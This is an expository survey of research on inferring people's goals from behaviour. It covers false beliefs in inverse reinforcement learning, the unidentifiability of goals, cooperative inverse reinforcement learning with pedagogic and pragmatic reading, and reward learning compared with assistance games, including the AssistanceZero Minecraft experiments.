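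If the noodle shop is closed, the second walk could also mean that the walker wanted noodles, didn't know the shop was closed, and settled for the café when she found out. If the program assumes she firmly believed the shop was open, the route fits best if she liked noodles a lot. If it assumes she didn't believe this, her liking for noodles made no difference to the route, so the route is no evidence about it. In the diverted train example, too, what the order reveals about the goal depends on what she believed about the train.

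In a third case, the same person walks three times and ends up at the donut store twice and the café once. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts and could account for the café visit only as noise.

They compared the program's inferences with people's. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. In another experiment, 71 people each explained one of two walks in writing, without being told whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. For both walks, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

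The agreement between 0.59 and 54% is weaker evidence than it looks. The 0.59 is a degree of confidence, while the 54% is a share of people. The 54% also has a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The walkers were invented, so nobody could check either answer against a real preference, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement. The written explanations are more persuasive because they show people attributing false beliefs to a walker to explain an odd route.

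### Learning a mistaken picture of the world

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people operating a machine whose controls they misjudge. They assumed that each person acts almost optimally given her beliefs about how the controls work, and inferred those beliefs before inferring her goals.

Their method first collects the person's actions on tasks whose goals the system knows. It then searches for beliefs about the controls that would make those actions sensible. When the system doesn't know the goal of a new task, it uses those beliefs to predict where she expects her next action to take her. It then carries out the action that will really take her there, or as close as possible, meaning the action whose real outcome probabilities differ least from the ones she expects.

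In one set of tests, Reddy and colleagues simulated a user on a grid who was wrong about what the buttons did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the rewards, but it succeeded once they gave it the user's mistaken beliefs about the buttons, which their method had learned. A rival method that learned the rewards and the beliefs at the same time did better than random guessing but much worse than their approach.

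They also tried the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People played as though gravity were weaker than it is, and crashed often. The program found that their play would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. With the program's help, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less.

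On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, a difference that could easily be chance. The players seem to have noticed that the assisted craft did what they meant, even though the program was replacing some of their commands.

Nobody knows what the players really believed about how the game worked, so their better scores are only indirect evidence that the program inferred those beliefs correctly. Each player's help came from a model trained on earlier players, which worked because people shared much the same misconception. The method also needs at least two tasks with known goals. With only one, it could explain any behaviour by assuming the person believes that every button leads straight to the target.

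An assistant could learn in this way, from trips whose purpose it knew, that the principal relies on the printed timetable. It would then interpret her order as an attempt to get what she expects, which is to travel on the 9:00, perhaps beside the colleague, and arrive at 11:00. One booking achieves all of that on a normal day. When the train is diverted, she can either travel with the colleague by train or arrive at 11:40 by coach, and the assistant can't tell which is closer to what she intended without knowing her goal.

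People can also reveal their goals by comparing short clips of behaviour, which is how developers often collect preferences for training AI systems. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a false belief can distort these comparisons. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the left edge, it reappears on the right. She therefore prefers a clip in which it moves left, away from the treasure. A learner that assumes she knows the layout may conclude that she values something on the left.

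Their remedy is to score each clip as the reward earned during it plus V, the value she expects to follow from the place where it ends:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

V can be wrong. The learner estimates r and V together, and the person's false belief about the edge of the grid becomes part of V. If two clips end in the same place, V cancels out and her choice depends only on r. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, if r and V fit all her choices, then r expresses her real preferences. A reward function must represent her preferences over whole futures, and she must judge each clip by a consistent picture of what would follow it. In that picture, where a clip ends must make no difference in the very long run. The theorem allows for her being wrong about the world, but it relies on a fixed link between her preferences and her choices.

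### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

Without such a link, a learner can conclude nothing about the goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and false beliefs. The paper assumes the learner knows her complete policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible state, so a failure to infer her goal can't be due to a shortage of data. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

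Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy π, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any goal. This is the strongest form of Hadfield-Menell's warning about learning goals from data alone.

Four explanations of the principal's order illustrate this. The values are for the two bookings as she sees them, with the train running normally.

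| Goal | Value of the 9:00 | Value of the coach | Planner | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the meeting | 4 | 3 | Picks the highest value | The 9:00 |
| Stay away from the meeting | −4 | −3 | Picks the lowest value | The 9:00 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Orders the 9:00 regardless | The 9:00 |
| Do exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value | The 9:00 |

The first two rows have opposite goals. In general, if p is a planner, its opposite −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Further observation of her behaviour cannot separate the two rows, since they predict the same behaviour in every situation. The difference matters a great deal to an assistant, which keeps the goal and discards the planner. On a diverted day, an assistant serving the first goal would book the coach, and one serving the second would put her on the 9:00 to make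 sure she missed the meeting. An assistant serving the goal in the last row would carry out her order exactly as given.

Nobody seriously thinks the principal is trying to miss the meeting and failing, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example, in which both explanations involve a sensible person. A poker player with a strong hand calls the bet of an opponent who has been betting very confidently, instead of folding. If she wants his money, she has probably worked out from the cards that she is likely to win. If she wants to charm him by letting him win, she has probably taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand. These goals are opposites, but she acts rationally either way. An observer could try to tell which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but interpreting that behaviour takes further assumptions about people.

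Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help identify the person's goal. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. A program can generate π by applying any compatible planner to its reward function, so even the simplest pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The pairs in the last two rows of the table need little more than π and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. Replacing a planner and goal with their opposites adds only two minus signs. This holds for any programming language in which such operations are short.

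They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the shortest one, because it has to record which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. This is open to challenge. The reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, especially if people really do have goals and plan for them. The same style of argument would also count against physics, where a "law" that lists every event fits the data as well as the real laws do. Even if this objection holds, simplicity would still be a poor guide to goals, because a goal and its opposite remain almost equally simple.

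Without further assumptions, an assistant can't even find a policy that is safe for every goal the person might have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some possible goal would make its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

### Assumptions that help

People often agree about what another person's goals are, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

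*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a program can infer a person's goals using a few such assumptions. One of its examples is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that attributed this to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

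Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to infer her goals, since someone who always picks the worst option also plans consistently. They then also assumed either that she is close to optimal or, as Reddy and colleagues had, that the learner knows her goals in some tasks. They trained a neural network to learn how 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator planned, and measured how much of the maximum reward an agent could earn by pursuing the goals the network inferred.

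| What the learner assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Every demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Every demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Demonstrators are close to optimal, with the details learned | 86.4% |
| The goals of some tasks are known | 89.5% |
| No starting assumption about optimality, and no known goals | 2.6% |

The assumption of near-optimality accounted for most of the difference. Learning the details also helped, but the neural network planned imperfectly. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1% and the network about 87%. From this, Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

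Some of their demonstrators had false beliefs about how likely each move was to go wrong. When these demonstrators otherwise chose without noise, an exact planner that wrongly assumed they were optimal still earned 97.5% or more. Their false beliefs changed their route but usually not where they ended up, so the learner could still infer their goals. Skalse and Abate's warning about small errors therefore seems to be about bad cases, such as the diverted train. There, the principal ends up somewhere she never meant to be, and a learner that assumes she chose that outcome will count her late arrival as a success.

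The learner's model of how a person chooses also affects how much error it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate showed that a learner that assumes perfect choice has no guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice tolerates more error, because it infers the right optimal behaviour for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, however irregular their remaining choices are. But the best action here is the one that is best in the real world, so the guarantee fails when a false belief leads the person to favour the wrong action.

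A mistake can be informative if the learner knows what kind of mistake it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a dangerous hole could try for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her move reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which shows the learner which one she wants.

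Some recent systems use a language model to model how people choose actions. *AutoToM* (2025) prompts one to estimate how likely an action is, given a person's goal and belief, and instructs it that "any action that does not align with the belief is very unlikely", except when the person is trying to hinder others. *BASIS* (2026) uses the same Bayesian terms to describe inferring a user's mistaken belief, such as when a programmer who has seen only an error message requests a fix that won't work. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to these systems too, so the goal or belief they infer depends on assumptions like the one in AutoToM's instruction, as well as on what the person did.

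## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

So far, the assistant has watched the principal book her trains and then inferred what she wanted. In an assistance game, she also has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how she would teach it in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the version of the game in which only her goal is hidden.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses the example of making coffee to explain two problems with plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first is that an assistant that inferred a person's reward function and adopted it as its own would want coffee for itself. Designers can easily avoid this by giving the assistant the fixed aim of earning reward for the person. The second problem is harder. IRL assumes that the person does her task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her, but making coffee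 efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. It would be better for her to explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is, and for the assistant to ask about any button it doesn't recognise.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the definition with a principal who needs office supplies. She can make two items by hand before the assistant, which is much faster, makes the rest. Only she knows how much she values paperclips compared with staples.

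| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | The stock of paperclips and staples, and the round number |
| Aᴴ | The principal's actions | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The assistant's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The stock grows by whatever they make |
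| Θ | The possible goals | Every θ from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward both players receive, which depends on θ | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and goal, which both players know | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

The game starts with a state and a goal drawn at random from P₀, and only the principal sees the goal. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions, then receive the same reward and see what the other did.

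As in any assistance game, there is no separate reward for teaching or learning. The principal teaches because her reward includes what the assistant earns later, so she may accept a little less reward now to help it choose better.

### Paperclips and staples

A principal who acts as if she were alone makes two of whichever item she prefers. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is always worth 1. She therefore makes one of each only if she is indifferent between the two items.

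If she makes two staples, the assistant learns only that θ is below 1/2. Its best option is to act on the average of the remaining values, which is 1/4. At θ = 1/4, 90 staples are worth 90 × 3/4 = 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples.

This goes badly for a principal whose θ is 0.49. Her two staples are worth 1.02 and the assistant's 90 are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. Suppose instead that she makes one of each, and the assistant takes this to mean she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

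Making staples brings her 92(1 − θ) in total and making one of each brings her 51, so one of each is better than staples once θ passes 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, paperclips become better than one of each once θ passes 51/92, about 0.554. A teaching principal therefore makes one of each when θ is between these two values, and the assistant's best reply to that policy is to make 50 of each.

The expected totals, over all values of θ, are:

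Acting as if alone: 1.5 + 67.5 = 69

Teaching: (82/92) × 71.5 + (10/92) × 51 ≈ 69.27

Here 82/92 is the chance that θ lies outside the middle range, and 71.5 is the average total when it does. The gain of 0.27 from a single well-chosen action is small, but it is about 98% of the possible improvement, because the expected total would have been only 69.28 if the assistant had known θ from the start. The entire gain goes to the principals with θ in the middle range, about 11% of the total, who gain 2.5 on average.

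Teaching can help even when the assistant's learning method doesn't account for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a principal who steers a robot around a grid while a standard inverse reinforcement learning program learns which areas she values. A principal acting as an expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the program learns little about the others. One who wants to teach visits the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, the program earned more reward after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones. Teaching worked best when the program allowed for some mistakes by the principal. When it allowed for none, too many goals predicted the same path, and she couldn't show which was hers.

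### Reducing two players to one planner

Planning for two players with different information is usually hard because each has to consider everything the other may have seen, and the problem grows with their full observation histories. CIRL avoids this because only the goal is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" imagines a coordinator who sees what both players see but doesn't know the principal's goal, θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the assistant and a rule for the principal, such as "make staples if θ is below 41/92, one of each if it is in the middle range, and paperclips otherwise". The principal applies the rule to her own goal, and the coordinator sees the resulting action and updates its belief about θ. The goal is the only hidden part of this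 problem, so the number of states is just |S| × |Θ|. Every pair of policies in the original game has a counterpart in this problem that earns the same reward.

As in any POMDP, the assistant then doesn't need to remember the history of the game. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the principal's actions depend on these and the goal θ itself. The state and belief are therefore a sufficient statistic for the history, which makes CIRL exponentially easier than the general two-player problem.

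The coordinator still has many rules to choose from, because a rule must specify an action for every possible goal. There are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can combine each one with any of the assistant's |Aᴿ| actions. With three actions for each player and six goals, there are 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 combinations at every step.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the rules from the search. Planning algorithms work backwards from the end of the game, so at each step they have already computed how the assistant would respond to anything the principal might do. Since the principal knows her own goal, the algorithm can calculate her best action directly, and it only has to search over the assistant's three actions. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the computing time from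 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. The new method also works for a Boltzmann-rational principal, whereas the original reduction required her to be perfectly rational.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since shown that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. In their repeated version of the game, the principal's goal can change from round to round. They give efficient learning algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect. This limit applies even if one planner chooses both players' policies.

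Two separate players also have to coordinate. The best pair of policies assumes that they can agree on a plan before the principal learns her goal, which people rarely do with their assistants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues address this by having the principal change her policy only rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt.

### Pedagogic action and pragmatic reading

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) takes its terms for the two halves of this cooperation from research on how people teach and converse. A principal acts pedagogically when she takes into account what the assistant will learn from her action. The assistant reads her pragmatically if it assumes she is doing this, and literally if it assumes she is only trying to do the task.

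In one example, the principal wants soup but the assistant thinks she wants salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. A literal assistant learns too little from this to change its mind. A pragmatic assistant reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to confirm it, and concludes that she wants soup. She acts the same way with both assistants, but only the pragmatic one helps her finish the meal.

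Fisac and colleagues then simulated games with four recipes and a principal who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. A teaching principal and a pragmatic assistant cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a principal acting as if alone and an assistant that interpreted her actions literally. At β = 1, where she makes many more mistakes, the figures fell to 29% and 24%.

These signals rely on a shared convention, and more than one convention may work. If a principal can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, the blue button could just as well mean the red object and the red button the blue one, as long as both players expected it. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues expect assistants will need to do the same.

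Malik and colleagues examined whose part in the cooperation matters, the principal's or the assistant's. In their cooking game, the principal wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but can't tell the assistant which. If she acts as though she were alone, she may start with an ingredient that both recipes need. If she is trying to teach the assistant that she wants soup, she starts with the tomatoes, because the sandwich doesn't use them. If she is trying to teach it that she wants the sandwich, she does nothing on her first turn, because adding bread or meat would be more likely to confuse the assistant.

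The experiments with four recipes covered every combination of how the principal behaves and how the assistant expects her to behave. The "noisy" principals are Boltzmann-rational, so they sometimes make mistakes. Each figure is the share of simulated games that ended with the right meal.

| The principal | Assistant expects a perfect teacher | Expects a noisy teacher | Expects a perfect non-teacher | Expects a noisy non-teacher |
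|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches noisily | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Acts as if alone, perfectly | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Acts as if alone, noisily | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The differences between rows are much larger than those between columns. Success depended mainly on whether the principal actually taught, and a perfect teacher did just as well when the assistant expected a perfect non-teacher. Pragmatic reading therefore added little in this game, though it had prevented a failure in the soup example from Fisac and colleagues.

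Real people seem to teach when they have a reason to. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to cross a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Half of the people earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned whatever points another person would win after watching them. This second group went out of their way to step on safe colours, and often looped back over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. A standard IRL program also learned the tiles' values better from the second group's demonstrations.

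Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which 12 people cooked with two simulated assistants, one trained by CIRL and one by IRL. Ten of the 12 preferred the CIRL assistant, although it was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes. The experimenters had told participants which assistant expected teaching, which may have influenced both their behaviour and their ratings. Even so, many said they had behaved much the same way with both.

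### The ceiling on literal reading

In some games, a principal who faces a literal assistant cannot make herself understood however well she chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, works out when this happens. Suppose an action is among the best for her real goal and also for some other goal. If she has k equally good actions under her real goal and m under the other, with k no larger than m, a literal assistant that thinks she never makes mistakes will calculate:

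P(real goal | action) = m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

Here b is the probability the assistant gave the principal's real goal beforehand. The result is below 1 whenever b is. Assuming a more rational principal cannot raise it, because the formula is already for a perfectly rational one. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

One example is a block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and the principal and the assistant will each add one more. To build the squat shape, both must put their blocks at the side. To build the tall shape, one block goes at the side and the other on top, and it doesn't matter who places which.

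Suppose she wants the squat shape and the assistant gives that a probability of 20%. She puts her block at the side, the only correct move for her goal. Someone who wanted the tall shape would make the same move half the time. The literal assistant therefore raises its estimate to (2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or one in three. It still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the assistant would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have completed it by adding a block at the side.

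She gets the tall shape either way. The same happens whenever the assistant's initial belief in the tall shape is above 2/3, because a side block then leaves its belief in the squat shape below one half. Lazarski and Fisac call such an assistant incorrigible, meaning that no action available to the principal can correct it in time.

### Removing the ceiling with one round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac build a pragmatic assistant by starting with the literal one and supposing that it sometimes chooses the wrong block. They then work out what a principal would do if she expected to work with that literal assistant. The pragmatic assistant interprets its principal's moves as coming from this teaching principal.

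The calculation below uses the same 20% starting belief and a literal assistant that is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each misplaced block loses 1.

| She wants | Expected points if she builds at the side | Expected points if she builds on top |
|---|---|---|
| The squat shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The two moves were equally good before for someone who wants the tall shape, but now she should build on top. After a block on top, the literal assistant is certain of her goal and replies correctly 88% of the time. After a block at the side, it is less certain and replies correctly only 66% of the time. A block at the side must therefore come from someone who wants the squat shape. A pragmatic assistant that sees a side block adds another to complete the squat shape, however unlikely it had thought that shape beforehand.

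The signal comes entirely from the imagined assistant's mistakes. If the assistant always acted on its best guess, it would complete the tall shape after either move, so a principal who wanted the tall shape would again be indifferent between the two moves.

The pragmatic assistant can be certain only if the principal always makes her best move. If we apply the Boltzmann formula to the values in the table, a side block raises the assistant's belief in the squat shape to 71% when her β is 5. When her β is 1, the belief reaches only 31%, and the assistant still builds the tall shape.

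Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if the game meets two conditions. The best teaching actions for each goal must not be the best for any other goal. Teaching must also not lower the team's reward below what it would earn if the assistant had known the goal all along. In these games, which they call action-separable, a program can find the policies about as quickly as if it knew the goal.

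The block game meets both conditions, but the office-supplies game meets neither, because many values of θ share the same best teaching action and a principal with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to send her signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work any game in which several goals share a signal.

### When the principal does not teach

Pragmatic reading can backfire on a principal who is simply getting on with the task. In the block game, someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the assistant will put her block at the side half the time, and a pragmatic assistant will then build the squat shape. If the starting belief is accurate, so that 80% of principals want the tall shape, the chances of building the right shape are:

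| The principal | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |

These figures assume that she makes no mistakes. An assistant that doesn't know whether she is teaching should read her pragmatically only if the chance that she is teaching is above one half. If 95% of principals wanted the tall shape, that chance would have to be above about 89%. The assistant has to be surer that she is teaching when a pragmatic reading would overrule stronger evidence.

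Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that mistakes in one direction are always at least as costly as mistakes in the other. In any game with a shared reward, the pairs rank as follows:

teaching + pragmatic ≥ teaching + literal ≥ alone + literal ≥ alone + pragmatic

The proof has three steps. First, a pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a teaching principal. Second, with a literal assistant, a principal who teaches does at least as well as one who acts as if alone, because her teaching is meant to help that assistant. Third, a literal assistant is the best partner for a principal who acts as if alone. A teaching principal with a literal assistant therefore never does worse than a principal who acts as if alone with a pragmatic assistant.

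Milli and Dragan also tested the two kinds of assistant on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues. The literal assistant inferred the tile values slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference could have been due to chance. One reason may be that not everyone teaches the way the model describes. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, but it was still more accurate than the literal assistant. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

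CIRL also doesn't account for a principal who is wrong about her situation. Like the standard IRL assistant in the train calculation, a CIRL assistant assumes that she knows about the diversion, so it misreads her order for the 9:00 as evidence that she doesn't mind missing the meeting. If it also assumes that she chose the order to inform it, it may become even more confident of this, although she never meant to send that signal.

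Lazarski and Fisac reply that even if the model of the principal is wrong, pragmatic reading makes the assistant more responsive to what she does and so gives her more control. The block game supports this. She can't get the squat shape with a literal assistant that strongly expects the tall one, but with a pragmatic assistant she can get either, by building at the side or on top. However, she has to know how the assistant will interpret her moves, and people who don't know this still succeed 60% of the time. Their argument is more convincing for a principal who uses the same assistant every day and can learn how it responds than for someone using it once.

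An assistant could also try to learn whether its principal is teaching. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a robot learned a person's reward function more accurately when it kept a probability for each way she might teach than when it assumed a single way. Milli and Dragan tried a similar approach on the tile demonstrations, using a model that mixed teaching and ordinary behaviour. The model predicted people's moves much better, but the pragmatic assistant's inferences about the tiles did not improve. An assistant infers a goal from how behaviour differs between goals, and a model can predict behaviour well overall while getting those differences wrong.

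## Learning a reward first or learning while assisting

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant learns what the principal wants while working for her. Most AI assistants in use today come from a simpler design, reward learning, in which developers first estimate a reward function from people's feedback and then train the assistant to maximise that estimate.

The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices:

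P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β equal to 1. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The scores are fixed by then, so the assistant gains nothing by checking whether they match what a particular person wants. *AssistanceZero* points out that training on single replies also discourages clarifying questions, because a question rarely scores well on its own.

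In the assistance design, a single policy does the learning and the acting.

| | Reward learning | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | The reward during the first stage; nothing during the second, when the estimate counts as the truth | The goal θ, throughout |
| Who models whom | Developers model how people give feedback | The assistant models how the principal acts and will respond; she may model the assistant too |
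| When learning stops | Before the assistant starts to act | It need not stop |
| What it costs to compute | Ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward | Planning with a hidden goal (a POMDP), which is intractable in general |

### Dough first, filling later

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) uses a kitchen example to show what learning while assisting makes possible. A robot has to bake an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, but it doesn't know which one the principal wants, and she is busy elsewhere. Since every pie needs dough, the robot should make the dough now and find out which filling she wants when she is free.

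Suppose the dough takes 20 minutes, filling and baking take another 40, and she will be back in 20. She is equally likely to want any of the three fillings. A reward learner that acts on its current estimate has a pie ready after 60 minutes, with a one-in-three chance of the right filling. If it waits to learn her preference before starting, the right pie is ready after 80 minutes. The assistive robot makes the dough, learns the filling when she returns, and has the right pie ready after 60 minutes.

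A better estimate wouldn't help the reward learner, because the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet. It plans as if it will learn nothing more, so it has no reason to leave the choice of filling open. The assistive robot can also wait to ask a question until the answer matters, for example by asking what to do with wormy apples only after finding one. Since the principal works in the same kitchen, the robot can learn from what she does there as well as from her answers.

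Shah, Freire and colleagues show that reward learning is a special case of assistance, in which the assistant and the principal first only communicate, and then the assistant acts alone. With the same model of the principal, the best assistive policy therefore does at least as well as the best reward-learning policy. Developers could repeat the two stages, collecting new feedback and training again, but a robot that makes pies would then update its estimate of the reward only between pies, not after making the dough and before choosing the filling.

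Acting on an inferred reward can also make an assistant too cautious. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* studies a robot that enters someone's home and infers her preferences from how she has kept it. If she has a vase in the middle of the room, she probably doesn't want it broken. But a robot that just maximises the inferred reward will try to leave everything as it is, because its evidence comes from a room she has already arranged to suit herself. In an assistance game, the same inference is only a prior, which the robot updates when she asks for a change.

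Assistance has been far less popular in practice than learning a reward first. Lawrence Chan, who began working on these models in 2017, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that by 2022 training on a learned reward had become the default, in a much cruder form than the theory proposed. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings.

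### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* is the most serious attempt so far to overcome that difficulty. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, and theirs has about 10⁴⁰⁰. The principal wants to build a particular house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten types of block, including air. Only she can see the plan, but she and the assistant both see the building and each other's moves. Both gain 1 point when a move brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 point when a move takes it further away.

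They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error. A simulated principal working alone finished 70.8% of the house on average, using 200 moves that placed or broke a block. With the PPO assistant, she finished 71.6%, using 203 such moves. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned from its rewards mainly to leave the blocks alone. Its reward also depended on everything the principal did, so the effect of its own moves was hard to detect. When it was rewarded only for its own moves and had extra training in placing the right blocks, it contributed 7.2% of the house. That reward is risky because the assistant could gain by stopping the principal from placing her own blocks.

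Their algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game and what counts as winning, but an assistant is given neither the principal's next move nor the reward, so a neural network predicts both from everything that has happened so far. For each cell in the grid, the network gives the probability of each type of block in the plan.

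The search tries a move for the assistant and samples a reply from its predictions of the principal's moves. It averages the reward over the possible goals, updates its predictions as though both moves had happened, and continues from there. Suppose the network gives an empty cell a 60% chance of being stone in the plan. Placing stone there earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At 40%, it would lose 0.2. The search also takes into account that the principal's next few moves may reveal more about the plan. Meanwhile, the assistant can dig the foundations, which takes little knowledge of the house, just as the robot could make dough for any pie.

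With this assistant, the same simulated principal finished 79.8% of the house using 158 moves, and the assistant built 27% of it. Turning the search off after training made no difference, because the network had already learned to choose the moves the search would have found. A version without memory built nothing useful, as one would expect if the assistant has to gather evidence about the goal as it works.

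How well the assistant performs depends on the simulated principal it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared them with eight simulated builders. After five minutes, the people had finished 42% of a house on average. A builder trained only to maximise reward had finished over 95%, and the best builder trained only to imitate the recordings had finished about 17%. A builder that combined imitation with search reached 44% and also predicted people's moves well. Assistants trained with the near-perfect builders did worst when paired with other builders, so a wrong model of the principal hurts this design too.

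They then compared their assistant with two others. One works like an autocomplete tool, predicting the principal's next move and making it when confident. The other was further trained to imitate an experienced player helping someone else build. The figures below use the builder that combined imitation with search.

| Assistant | House finished | Principal's moves | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
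| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also tried AssistanceZero. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order and without being told which helper was which. On average, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it could break the rest.

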